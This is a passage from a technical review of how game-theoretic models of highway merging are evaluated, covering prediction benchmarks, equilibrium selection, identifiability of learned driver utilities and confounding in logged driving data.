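The recordings came from highD, a collection of drone footage of German highways, and from a highway dataset that Geiger and Straehle published with the paper. They kept scenes in which one car merged from the ramp, another was in the rightmost lane, and all other cars were too far away to interact with the two. This left 25 scenes from highD and 23 from the new dataset. They used four-fold cross-validation, training on three quarters of the scenes and validating on the remaining quarter, with a different quarter held out each time.

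They compared two versions of the model with two neural predictors, CS-LSTM and MFP. The basic version is TGL. In the other, TGL-D, the network predicts how far each driver's desired speed differs from the current speed and keeps the result within a plausible range. The table gives the mean absolute error in metres, both averaged over a seven-second horizon and at its end.

| | TGL | TGL-D | CS-LSTM | MFP |
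|---|---|---|---|---|
| **highD, average** | 3.6 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| **highD, at 7 s** | 7.9 | 6.1 | 10.1 | 9.8 |
| **New dataset, average** | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| **New dataset, at 7 s** | 7.3 | 5.9 | 7.2 | 7.1 |

Both versions did clearly better than the neural predictors on highD. On the new dataset, the basic version had no advantage, and TGL-D's error was 0.4 metres lower than CS-LSTM's. With 23 scenes, a change of about nine metres in one scene's average error would erase that lead. Geiger and Straehle caution that the datasets are small and the significance of the results limited. The paper describes no test set apart from the validation scenes, and training stopped early based on validation error. If the same scenes were used to choose when to stop and to calculate the final score, the reported errors are somewhat too low.

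The result is consistent with the idea that built-in assumptions about driving help when there are only about 19 scenes to learn from. It is weaker evidence that modeling the interaction as a game helps, because TGL-D's advantage over TGL comes from a sensible limit on desired speeds, which is unrelated to how drivers respond to each other. A version without interaction between drivers or a constant-velocity baseline would have helped to separate the two effects, but the paper reports neither.

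The score also covers only the most probable mode and ignores how probable it was. The paper does not report how often the model predicted the merging order correctly, which is a notable gap because the order is the information a planner needs most.

A later and much larger test was less favourable. In *Energy-based Potential Games for Joint Motion Forecasting and Control*, Diehl, Klosek and colleagues (2023) developed a successor that also uses a potential function but does not require it to be concave, a condition they consider too restrictive for curved lanes and other real roads. They compared it with the trajectory game learner on exiD, a set of drone recordings of German highway entries and exits. Each of their 290,735 samples contained four road users, at least one of whom changed lane, and the test scenes came from a location absent from the training data.

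The trajectory game learner had a joint minADE of 1.16 metres over four seconds with five joint modes, the same as constant velocity with a single prediction. The successor scored 0.99 metres with the same underlying network as the learner. The learner's most probable joint prediction had road users overlapping in 4.8 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent for constant velocity. Diehl and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and had to adapt it to a new network, so the comparison may understate the original's performance. Even so, the learner's advantage on 25 highD scenes did not carry over to a large sample of similar traffic.

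### The braking decision

For the decision test, Geiger and Straehle reversed the usual roles in the merge, putting the ego vehicle in the highway lane and a human-driven car on the ramp. Near the end of the ramp, the ego vehicle develops a technical fault and has to make an emergency stop without causing the other car to crash into it. They represented the fault by manually setting the ego vehicle's desired speed to zero, then ran the solver.

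It returned two local equilibria. In one, the ego vehicle stops completely and the ramp car merges in front of it, touching the end of the ramp. In the other, both cars slow down and the ramp car merges behind the ego vehicle, which keeps rolling slowly. Geiger and Straehle call this a toy scenario and say they feel the solutions are sensible. They also take the result as a sign that the model generalises, since no car in the recordings brakes to a halt.

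The test does show that an engineer can change one parameter with a clear meaning and get back complete plans for both cars, which the neural predictors in the comparison could not readily provide. It does not show whether the plans are good, because the researchers did not score them, compare them with another method's plans, or test them against a simulated driver. The ramp car's trajectory in each diagram is the model's own prediction of what the human driver will do, so the diagrams cannot be used to check that prediction.

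There is also reason to doubt the learned utilities. How much room the ego vehicle leaves for the ramp car depends heavily on θ_dist. Geiger and Straehle report that the network predicting each scene's preferences often began to overfit before training had properly learned θ_dist and the other parameters shared by all scenes. An appendix also proves, for a simpler game between two pedestrians, that trajectories do not generally determine all the parameters. The prediction errors could therefore be reasonably low even if θ_dist, the weight that matters most for this decision, was inaccurate.

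### Choosing between equilibria

Even with perfectly learned utilities, the ego vehicle would still have to choose between stopping and rolling forward. Game theorists call this problem *equilibrium selection*. Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that knowing the game does not solve it. They suggest that the network that weights the modes may help, but they trained that network only on ordinary merges and did not use it to choose in the braking test.

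The choice matters because each equilibrium is a plan for two cars, and the ego vehicle controls only one of them. It may act on one equilibrium while the human driver acts on the other. These invented utilities for the ego vehicle illustrate the risk:

| | Ramp car merges ahead | Ramp car merges behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego vehicle stops** | −2 | −4 |
| **Ego vehicle rolls forward** | −20 (near-collision) | −1 |

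The ego vehicle does better in the equilibrium where it rolls forward (−1) than in the other one (−2). But suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the ramp driver merges ahead whatever the ego vehicle does. Rolling forward is then worth 0.3 × (−20) + 0.7 × (−1) = −6.7 on average and stopping is worth −3.4, so stopping is better. If the chance is only 5 per cent, rolling forward is worth −1.95 and stopping −3.9, so rolling forward is better. Merging behind is the most probable outcome in both cases, so a prediction test that scores only the most probable mode cannot distinguish a model that assigns a 30 per cent probability to merging ahead from one that assigns 5 per cent.

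Researchers have proposed several selection rules. The planner in *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (2023) picks the Nash equilibrium with the lowest total cost to the ego vehicle and the surrounding vehicles. If there is no Nash equilibrium in definite actions, it uses a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits first and the other responds, with the ego vehicle as the responder. Diehl and colleagues have the ego vehicle carry out its part of the most probable joint mode, which would mean rolling forward at either 30 or 5 per cent.

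The rule for selecting an equilibrium can change the outcome even when the utilities stay the same. In a simulated highway merge, *Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2020) found that the Stackelberg solution took longer to reach a merging decision than the Nash solution and led to a higher merging speed and a larger gap. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) concludes that the appropriate equilibrium depends on whether drivers are negotiating simultaneously or one has already committed. An evaluator should therefore treat the selection rule as part of the system under test. How to test it is still an open question, and *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists as future work testing whether game-based models select equilibria realistically in situations unlike their training data.

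### Turning the demonstration into a measurement

The braking scenario would make a useful decision test with some additions:

- A set of scenarios, fixed in advance, that varies the initial gap, both speeds and the moment of the fault. A single starting position says little about how often the model fails.
- Ramp drivers who respond to the ego vehicle and whose behaviour does not come from the learned game. Some of them should merge ahead when the model expects them to merge behind.
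- A selection rule chosen before the runs, so that the ego vehicle commits to one action in each scenario.
- A score from outside the model, such as regret, or collisions, smallest gap and hardest braking.
- Simple alternatives facing the same drivers. One could always brake at a fixed rate, and another could plan around a constant-velocity forecast. A version of the game with hand-set weights would show whether learning the utilities helped.
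- Repeated training on different subsets of the recordings, to see whether the recommended action changes with the data.

Most of the list is ordinary experimental practice. Modeling the responding drivers is the difficult part, because the recordings contain no examples of people reacting to an emergency stop.

### What later game-based models were tested on

Later work has supplied some of these elements, though usually not all of them for the same model. Diehl and colleagues ran their learned game in closed loop on left turns in CARLA, a driving simulator, but reported the result as an illustration, in which the ego vehicle correctly anticipates that the other car will yield.

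Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) made the comparison missing from the 2021 prediction test, between a game and the same model without one. In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, they fitted both versions to the trajectories of 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C. In the version without the game, each driver reacts to fixed forecasts of the others and does not expect them to react back. Both versions fitted the training data almost equally well, with errors of 1.00 and 1.03 metres.

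The difference between the models appeared when they predicted the motion of vehicles left out of the fitting, given only the starting state and route. The game model's error was 0.47 metres lower for drivers with another vehicle nearby and 0.07 metres lower for the rest. This is good evidence that mutual anticipation improves prediction, although the gain is modest beside a total error of more than seven metres. Khakpour and colleagues also found that the model predicted the order in which vehicles passed correctly in seven of eight pairs when it was given each vehicle's final position.

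They then created 93 tight conflicts by shifting the timing of recorded vehicles and let the game control both vehicles in closed loop. Raising the weight on avoiding conflicts from 100 to 1,000 reduced the share of runs that ended in a collision from 43 to 12 per cent. The recordings had provided almost no information about this weight because the real vehicles rarely came close to each other. Adding a much stiffer penalty near contact eliminated the collisions. Since the same model drove both vehicles, the experiment tests whether the model is consistent and safe when interacting with itself, but does not show how a human would respond to it.

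Among these studies, *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests the decisions of a game-based planner most extensively. The planner, BIBeR (Bayesian Iterative Best Response), starts with up to 128 candidate trajectories for the ego vehicle and five predicted trajectories for each surrounding road user. It goes through the road users in turn, raising the weight of trajectories that score well against the current weights of everyone else's. After ten rounds, the ego vehicle follows its best trajectory. If a road user's observed movement fits the original forecast better than the reweighted one, the planner adjusts that road user's weights more cautiously. The researchers set the rewards for safety, progress and comfort by hand, so the tests evaluate reasoning with a game, not whether a learned utility is correct.

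BIBeR was tested on more than a thousand nuPlan scenarios and on interPlan, a set of 80 difficult scenarios built by hand, 30 of which involve lane changes in traffic. The most informative baseline is SPDM, a planner that generates the same candidate trajectories as BIBeR but assumes that other cars keep a constant velocity. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Scenarios and traffic | SPDM | BIBeR |
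|---|---|---|
| **Lane changes, rule-based traffic** | 84.07 | 81.17 |
| **Lane changes, learned traffic** | 63.40 | 70.03 |
| **Routine driving, learned traffic** | 88.53 | 87.36 |

The advantage of the game depends on how the other cars are controlled. Rule-based cars follow a simple formula for keeping their distance, and BIBeR's predictor, trained on human driving, forecasts them poorly. In that traffic, a version that first discards candidates that conflict with constant-velocity forecasts scored 84.53, barely ahead of SPDM. The clear gain came in lane changes among cars controlled by a neural network trained on human driving. BIBeR kept a safe time to collision in 26 of those 30 scenarios, compared with 20 for SPDM, but met the comfort limits in 22, compared with 28 for SPDM. These differences are uncertain with so few scenarios, and Distelzweig and colleagues call for more diverse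 interactive tests.

The order in which BIBeR updates the road users also affects which equilibrium it selects. In the planner's calculations, the other road users tend to adapt to the ego vehicle if it is updated first, and it adapts to them if it is updated last. Distelzweig and colleagues updated the ego vehicle first and found that updating it last reduced performance significantly, whereas changing the reward weights within reasonable ratios made little difference. The order reflects an assumption about who will give way. Assuming that the others would do so worked better in the benchmark, but those drivers were simulated, and human drivers might give way less often.

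## When different utilities explain the same recorded driving

Distelzweig and colleagues set their planner's rewards by hand. When a model instead learns utilities from recordings, several sets of weights may fit them equally well. A parameter is *identifiable* if enough data would leave only one possible value for it. When the weights are not identifiable, a model can have a prediction error of zero and still misrepresent drivers' preferences.

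### One recorded speed, many utilities

Suppose the ego vehicle is on the ramp in slow traffic, and the driver in the right-hand lane picks a speed a to maximise

−w(a − d)² − k·a

Here d is the driver's desired speed and w is how much the driver dislikes departing from it. The pressure from the ego vehicle, k, grows as the ego vehicle comes closer and makes driving fast less attractive. At the best speed the slope of the utility is zero, so −2w(a − d) − k = 0, which gives

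a = d − k/(2w)

In every recorded merge, k is 2 and the driver travels at 9 metres per second. The table compares two utilities that fit these recordings.

| | Speed in the logs (k = 2) | Speed if the ego vehicle moves closer (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| **w = 1, d = 10** | 9 m/s | 8 m/s |
| **w = 0.25, d = 13** | 9 m/s | 5 m/s |

Both have zero prediction error. Suppose the ego vehicle can merge safely only if the lane driver slows to 6 metres per second or less. Moving closer opens a large enough gap if the driver has w = 0.25, but not if the driver has w = 1, in which case the ego vehicle should wait.

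More recordings at k = 2 would not help determine w and d, because any positive w fits them exactly as long as d = 9 + 1/w. The predicted speed at pressure k is then 9 − (k − 2)/(2w), so the predictions agree at k = 2 and spread out as k moves away from it. At k = 4, the merge looks safe for any positive w up to one third and unsafe for any larger w.

### What varied recordings can settle

Logs in which k varies would separate the two utilities. At k = 1, the driver with w = 1 travels at 9.5 metres per second and the driver with w = 0.25 travels at 11. In general, speeds a₁ and a₂ at two pressures k₁ and k₂ determine both parameters:

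w = (k₂ − k₁) / (2(a₁ − a₂))  and  d = a₁ + k₁/(2w)

This assumes that the recorded drivers have the same w and d, and that the pressure they faced did not depend on what kind of drivers they were.

How much the pressure k varies between recordings also matters. Suppose recorded speeds scatter around the formula with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, and each unit of pressure slows one driver by 0.5 metres per second and the other by 2. If k is 1.9 in half the recordings and 2.1 in the other half, it takes about 400 recordings to separate the two slopes by three standard errors. If k is 1 in half and 3 in the other half, it takes four.

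Parameters can be identifiable in theory but not from a particular set of recordings. In *Identifiability of car-following dynamics*, Wang and Delle Monache (2021) studied four standard models of how a driver follows the car ahead. In theory, observing the gap between the cars is enough to determine the parameters of all four models under almost any conditions. But when they fixed the starting conditions and the input, a numerical search found that two of the models had distinct parameters that were indistinguishable in the data.

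An ego vehicle could also create the variation itself. In *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games*, Ward, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied a leader that chooses its own movements so that a follower's response reveals the follower's objective. If two candidate objectives give the follower's observed trajectory about the same probability, observing it barely changes the odds between them. The leader therefore picks its own trajectory to make the follower's predicted responses as different as possible for the two candidates that are hardest to tell apart.

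In one simulation, a driving assistant suggested trajectories to a driver who might go slower than suggested, follow the suggestion or go faster. Over 100 runs, suggestions chosen by the method identified the driver's type faster than random ones, but the gain became significant only after six seconds, which is a large part of a merge. The method also leaves out collision avoidance, and a real ego vehicle would have to limit how much it pressured other drivers just to learn about them.

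### Changes to a utility that leave behaviour the same

The worked example has only two parameters. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) covers much more flexible utilities and shows exactly what cannot be determined about them even from unlimited recordings of behaviour. In its setting, someone moves through a series of states and receives a reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies their weight by a discount factor γ. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action.

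What the recordings reveal depends on how people choose. An *optimal* driver always takes a best action. A *Boltzmann-rational* driver usually does but sometimes makes mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer:

probability of action a ∝ exp(β × A(s, a))

where A(s, a) is zero for a best action and negative for the others, by the amount of long-run reward they lose. The higher β is, the more reliably the driver picks the best action.

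Skalse and colleagues prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the reward up to two kinds of change. One is *potential shaping*, which replaces R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ assigns a number to each state. It amounts to paying a bonus for entering a state and taking it back on leaving. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 5 in the highway lane and 0 on the ramp. Merging then earns an extra 4.5, and each later step in the lane costs 0.5. The discounted costs add up to 4.5, so merging is exactly as attractive as before.

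The other change is *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average reward the same. Suppose a lane driver can either push ahead of a ramp car or hang back for a reward of 0. In the recorded traffic, ramp cars yield nine times in ten. The rewards below are invented and apply to pushing ahead.

| | Ramp car yields | Near miss | Average if 90% yield | Average if 50% yield |
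|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver A** | 2 | −8 | 1 | −3 |
| **Driver B** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Driver A fears near misses and driver B is indifferent to them, but in the recorded traffic, pushing ahead has a utility of 1 for both. They therefore push ahead equally often, and we can't tell them apart however much of this traffic we record.

Even more rewards fit the recorded driving if the driver is optimal, because changing the reward has no visible effect when the best actions in every state stay the same. An optimal driver always pushes ahead, whether doing so is worth 1 more than hanging back or 10 more. A Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 would push ahead 73 per cent of the time in the first case and almost always in the second, so the frequency of mistakes gives information about the size of the difference. Recordings of optimal drivers also provide little information about states that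 such drivers never enter, including most emergencies.

### Where the ambiguity is harmless

This ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same decisions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this holds for Boltzmann-rational behaviour when the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. The rewards that fit then differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which preserve the ranking of all policies. If the drivers are optimal instead, and the data show every optimal action in each state, the learned reward has the right best actions but may rank the other actions wrongly. This could matter when something blocks the best action and a planner has to choose among the others.

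The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics differ from those in the training data, a reward that fits the data perfectly can give an action any average value. In the table, when the ego vehicle yields only half the time, driver A now hangs back while driver B still pushes ahead. The ego vehicle is part of the lane driver's environment, so a self-driving car that merges more boldly than the recorded cars has changed the dynamics.

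A change in the discount factor causes a similar problem. With γ = 0.9, the shaped reward in the merging example added nothing overall. If a planner used the same reward with γ = 0.5, the bonus would still count as 4.5 but the later penalties would total only 0.5, leaving a net 4 in favour of merging. Skalse and Abate show that even a slight change in the dynamics or the discount factor can make the error as large as their measure allows.

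These worst-case results show that a badly wrong reward can fit the data, not that a learning method will usually find one. The result about dynamics also assumes that the reward can vary with the outcome of an action. If reward depends only on the state and the action, it cannot be redistributed across outcomes, and potential shaping is the only ambiguity left. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces that narrower result to work in econometrics from 2002.

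Stronger assumptions about the form of the utility can make transfer more reliable. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) studies games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and finds that learned costs carry over to sufficiently similar dynamics, with performance falling in proportion to the difference. Experiments with real robots supported this. Most driving models also restrict the utility to a few features, so the worst case probably overstates their risk. But the restriction has to be correct, and even then it may not be enough to identify the utility. The utility in the worked example has a very simple form, yet logs with a single value of k did not determine it.

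Data from several environments also help. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 2022 proof guarantees transfer if the environments differ enough, even when the reward remains partly unknown. Recordings with different values of k are a simple case.

### Identifiability in games

When drivers respond to each other, the evaluator must recover several utilities at once. This is difficult because trajectories may not determine all the parameters, as Geiger and Straehle found in a game between two pedestrians. The pedestrians walk along straight paths that cross at right angles, and each chooses a constant speed. Their utilities include a shared penalty for coming close to each other, and each pedestrian also has a separately weighted penalty for departing from a desired speed.

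That makes four unknowns, a desired speed and a speed weight for each pedestrian, and only two observed speeds. Geiger and Straehle prove that if the speed weights are fixed, the desired speeds are identifiable, provided the equilibrium does not lie on the edge of the region that the solver searches. The reason is the same as in the merge. At an equilibrium, each pedestrian's desired speed satisfies

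d = a − g/(2w)

where a is the chosen speed, w is the speed weight and g is how much the shared term improves for each unit of extra speed. The observed speeds determine g, so choosing w determines d.

Fixing the weights makes the answer unique but not necessarily correct. In the merging example, an engineer who fixes w at 1 will always recover a desired speed of d = 10 from the logs, even if the driver has w = 0.25 and d = 13. Every fit would then lead to the decision to wait.

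Recordings cannot reveal some parts of a driver's utility, however varied they are. In Geiger and Straehle's class of games, the term that depends only on other people's trajectories does not affect the equilibria, but it can still affect the ego vehicle's decision. In the lead-or-follow game, the two merging orders each gave the drivers a total utility of 3. Suppose the lane driver also dislikes being overtaken by a ramp car and loses 6 whenever the ramp car leads, whatever the lane driver does. Both merging orders remain equilibria, but the total when the ramp car leads falls to −3. A planner that picks the equilibrium with the highest total utility would now follow. If the lane driver instead enjoyed letting people in and gained 6, the same planner would lead. The drivers' equilibrium behaviour would be the same in both cases.

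In many games, the recorded actions also leave the overall scale of a utility undetermined. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, fit utilities by minimising the total amount that players could gain by changing only their own actions. Doubling all the weights in the utilities doubles every possible gain but doesn't change any player's best action. Setting all the weights to zero reduces the loss to zero, because no action then gains a player anything. The researchers therefore suggest a constraint, such as requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to one. They note that this removes only the ambiguity of scale, and that a model can still predict perfectly with errors in its recovered parameters.

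### Recovering known utilities

An evaluator can measure errors in the parameters directly when the true utilities are known. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, did this for games in which two drivers each choose to go or wait. They compared three methods, which differ in what they assume about the drivers:

- ICE, an existing method, looks for utilities that make the observed choices a *correlated equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, a shared signal, much like a traffic light, recommends an action to each driver, and neither gains by ignoring it.
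- CE-ML also assumes a correlated equilibrium, but finds the utilities and the equilibrium that make the observed choices most probable.
- LBR-ML assumes that each driver responds to the other's last action and makes random mistakes. It estimates a rationality level for each driver along with the weights.

In one experiment, the researchers chose the weights for an abstract game of chicken and sampled choices from one of its correlated equilibria. In another, the game represented an uncontrolled intersection, with eight weights per driver for factors such as urgency and collision risk. The table gives the average error in the recovered weights. The last row, calculated from the true weights, gives the error from guessing equal weights in the chicken game and all zeros at the intersection, without using any data.

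| | Chicken, 500 samples | Chicken, 2,000 samples | Intersection, 500 samples | Intersection, 2,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ICE** | 0.133 | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| **CE-ML** | 0.133 | 0.084 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| **LBR-ML** | 0.155 | 0.131 | 0.041 | 0.043 |
| **Simple guess** | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

CE-ML recovered the weights best and came closest to the true frequencies of the four combinations of actions. It had an advantage because the data came from the kind of equilibrium it assumes. With 500 samples of the chicken game, none of the methods did much better than the guess. At the intersection, four times as much data made almost no difference to any of them, which suggests that the remaining error came mostly from the methods and the game rather than from too few samples.

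LBR-ML's error in the chicken game jumped to 0.433 at 1,000 samples before falling again. Its estimated rationality levels rose from 0.5 to 2 at the same point. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues attribute the jump to greater sensitivity to sampling noise. The scale of the weights may also have contributed, because the formula for the drivers' choices multiplies the weights by the rationality level. A model with four times the rationality and weights a quarter as large therefore predicts the same behaviour.

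In simulated traffic, CE-ML predicted 86.4 per cent of actions correctly and ICE 41.8 per cent when a signal told each driver what to do. When the drivers acted independently, neither method matched the data well, because the assumption of a correlated equilibrium no longer held. LBR-ML was correct 72.6 per cent of the time, both with its rationality levels fixed at 1 and with estimated levels of 1 and 3, but the estimated version matched the frequencies of the joint actions more closely.

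The uncoordinated traffic is the most realistic of these tests, but it has no true utilities to check the weights against. Real driving logs also lack them. A method's weights can therefore be checked only on artificial drivers, and the results above suggest that even weights that pass deserve little trust when drivers behave very differently from what the method assumes.

### When drivers are not rational in the assumed way

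Every method that infers utilities needs a rule connecting what drivers want to what they do, and some errors in that rule are harmless. Skalse and Abate show that if drivers are Boltzmann-rational and the evaluator assumes the wrong β, only the scale of the learned reward changes, so it still ranks all ways of behaving correctly. (The scale does matter if engineers add a hand-set penalty to the learned reward.) If the aim is only to find the best action, a Boltzmann model works for any drivers who take every action sometimes and the best action most often. A model that assumes perfectly optimal drivers has no comparable margin for error. None of these models is guaranteed to work if the evaluator is even slightly wrong about the drivers' discount factor or the dynamics.

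Systematic biases are harder to account for than random mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learning rewards with the correct model of a bias to learning them while assuming Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption made the inferred rewards much worse, both in randomly generated problems and in a driving environment. But in many cases, identifying the type of bias was enough. A model that correctly assumed people were short-sighted but got the degree wrong did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

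Estimating β from the data is a weaker remedy. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found this useful, but also found that a Boltzmann model could not always represent systematically biased behaviour, even with a well-chosen β.

A bias can mislead even when the logs seem varied enough. Suppose the lane driver has w = 0.5 and d = 9 but doesn't notice the ego vehicle until k exceeds 3. In logs with k between 0 and 2, the driver always travels at 9 metres per second. A model that assumes full attention would fit these logs by treating the driver as someone who won't slow for anyone. It would then predict 9 metres per second at k = 4, when the driver would actually slow to 5. This mistake makes the ego vehicle wait unnecessarily. It would be dangerous with a driver who gives way to mild pressure but resents strong pressure.

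Information missing from the model can have the same effect as a bias. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel choices, notes that a learned reward can include the effects of beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. If a driver keeps going because a lorry is close behind, a model that omits the lorry may represent this as a preference for small gaps.

### Checks an evaluator can run

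A simple check is to refit the model from several starting points. If the fits have similar prediction errors but very different weights, the data do not determine the weights. If the weights agree, the data may still not determine them, because many training methods favor small weights, which can lead every run to the same arbitrary answer. A better check is to fix one weight at a series of values and refit the others each time. In the merging example, the error would stay at zero for every positive value of w, so the data cannot show which positive value is right. Wang and Delle Monache's numerical search also looks for different parameter values that fit the same trajectory.

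The evaluator next tests whether the differences matter by giving the same planner each fit whose error is within the noise of the best one and comparing the chosen actions. The scenes should include situations that the logs cover poorly, such as an ego vehicle closer than any recorded car. If the planner chooses the same action with every fit, the ambiguity is harmless in that scene. If the actions differ, the evaluator can calculate how much value is lost by relying on the wrong fit. Suppose waiting is worth 0, merging is worth 3 if the lane driver slows enough, and merging is worth −20 otherwise. At k = 4, a planner that assumes w = 0.25 merges and loses 20 if w is actually 1. The opposite mistake leads it to wait and miss a gain of only 3, so waiting is safer without better data.

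Comparing weights directly can mislead, since very different weights may be equivalent and similar ones may lead to different actions. Skalse and Abate propose a family of distances between reward functions that first remove differences due to potential shaping, S′-redistribution and scale. A small distance between two rewards guarantees that optimising one loses little as measured by the other, while a large distance means that the loss is large in the worst case. The guarantee holds only for the dynamics used in the calculation, so an evaluator should use the dynamics that the ego vehicle will create rather than those in the logs.

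Finally, the evaluator can test whether the method recovers known utilities by choosing some, simulating drivers who have them, and fitting the model to the simulated trajectories. The simulation should match the real logs in starting positions, number of scenes and measurement noise, because a method that recovers utilities from clean, varied data may still fail on 48 similar merges. The evaluator should put the true and recovered weights on the same scale before comparing them, and compare the error with that of a guess made without any data. The evaluator can also check whether the planner chooses the same actions with both sets of weights.

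The test is too easy if the simulated drivers follow exactly the rule the method assumes. Repeating it with drivers who look only a second ahead, or who notice the ego vehicle late, shows how quickly the recovered utilities and the planner's decisions worsen when that assumption fails.

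## Predicting responses to actions the logs do not show

A black-box predictor avoids the problem of unidentified utilities, but a planner still needs it to predict whether the driver in the lane will yield if the ego vehicle merges now, and the logs may not contain enough information to determine this. Counting how often drivers yielded when recorded cars merged may overestimate the chance of yielding, because people in the logs tended to merge when something suggested that the other driver would let them in.

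### Why the recorded frequency can mislead

Suppose half of the drivers in the lane are courteous and yield to 90 per cent of merge attempts, while the rest yield to 10 per cent. Ramp drivers can partly tell the two groups apart, so they try to merge in 80 per cent of encounters with courteous drivers and 20 per cent of encounters with the others.

| Lane driver | Encounters | Merge attempts | Yields |
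|---|---|---|---|
| **Courteous** | 500 | 400 | 360 |
| **Other** | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 500 | 370 |

In this log, lane drivers yielded to 370 of 500 merge attempts, or 74 per cent. If the ego vehicle merged in every encounter, 450 of the courteous drivers and 50 of the others would yield, or 50 per cent overall. If a merge scores 2 when the driver yields and −3 when the ego vehicle has to brake and drop back, its expected score is 0.7 at 74 per cent and −0.5 at 50 per cent, so a planner that uses the logged rate would merge when it should wait.

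The 74 per cent figure is correct for a car that chooses when to merge as the recorded drivers did, but not for one that merges because its route requires it. The lane driver's courtesy influenced both whether the recorded driver merged and whether the lane driver yielded, which statisticians call *confounding*. A longer log would make the 74 per cent estimate more precise but would not remove the confounding.

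The gap closes if the model's inputs include the signs that the recorded drivers saw. Suppose the lane car sometimes eases off slightly, which courteous drivers do in 80 per cent of encounters and the others in 20 per cent. A model given this information can learn that 74 per cent of drivers yield after easing off and 26 per cent yield otherwise. Each situation makes up half of all encounters, so the average is 50 per cent. However, the log must also contain some merges in which the lane car did not ease off. If ramp drivers merged only when it did, the model would have to extrapolate to estimate the 26 per cent.

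Without the signs, the log is only enough to give a range for how often a car that always tries to merge would succeed. Ramp drivers tried to merge in half of the encounters, and 74 per cent of those attempts succeeded. In the other half, anywhere from none to all of the lane drivers might have yielded, so the car's success rate lies between 37 and 87 per cent. Merging is the better choice if that rate is above 60 per cent, so this log is not enough to decide whether to merge without further assumptions.

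Real logs omit some of the signs that drivers respond to. *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (Etesami and Geiger, 2020) gives the example of drone recordings of highways, which may not show indicator lights. A car in the slow lane signals, a car behind it in the fast lane brakes, and the first car then changes lane. A model trained without data on the indicator light learns that the slow-lane car changes lane only when the fast-lane car brakes. It would wrongly predict that if the fast-lane car keeps its speed, the slow-lane car will stay in its lane. Acting on that prediction could lead to a crash. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of car horns, which drivers hear but visual data do not record.

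A car can sometimes match the performance of recorded drivers who saw more than the log contains. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, study when this is possible, using a highway example in which the log omits the tail light of the car in front. If the light affects both the driver's choice of acceleration and its outcome, copying the recorded behaviour can fail. In a toy version, the demonstrators earn the maximum reward of 1 and a perfect copy of their observed behaviour earns 0.5. If the light affects only the driver's choice, the recorded positions and speeds are enough to match the drivers' performance.

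### Three kinds of prediction

H is the recorded history of the scene, a is the ego vehicle's plan, and Y is the other driver's future behavior. The table shows three kinds of prediction for the merge. In the table, an encounter without a merge attempt counts as one in which the lane driver did not yield.

| Prediction | Notation | Meaning | Chance of yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marginal** | p(Y ∣ H) | What the driver will do, whatever the ego vehicle does | 37% |
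| **Conditional** | p(Y ∣ H, a) | What drivers did in cases where the recorded car did a | 74% |
| **Interventional** | p(Y ∣ H, do(a)) | What the driver will do if the ego vehicle is made to do a | 50% |

The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causality and marks an action imposed from outside. Let c stand for the lane driver's courtesy. The conditional and interventional predictions are then

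p(Y ∣ H, a) = Σ p(c ∣ H, a) p(Y ∣ H, a, c)

p(Y ∣ H, do(a)) = Σ p(c ∣ H) p(Y ∣ H, a, c)

where both sums run over the possible values of c. The response of each type of driver is the same in both formulas, and only the weights differ. Observing a recorded merge raises the probability that the lane driver was courteous from 0.5 to 0.8, giving 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Deciding to merge does not make anyone more courteous, so the weights stay at 0.5 and the result is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

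Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) state the general condition for the two to agree in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*: the logged action must carry no information about the world beyond the history. They also distinguish both from a *counterfactual* prediction, which concerns one recorded encounter and uses what happened in it. If the log shows that a lane driver yielded, that driver was almost certainly courteous (360 of the 370 who yielded were). This inference would help in investigating a crash, but a planner can't use it to choose its next action because the outcome hasn't happened yet.

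### Conditioning on a whole plan

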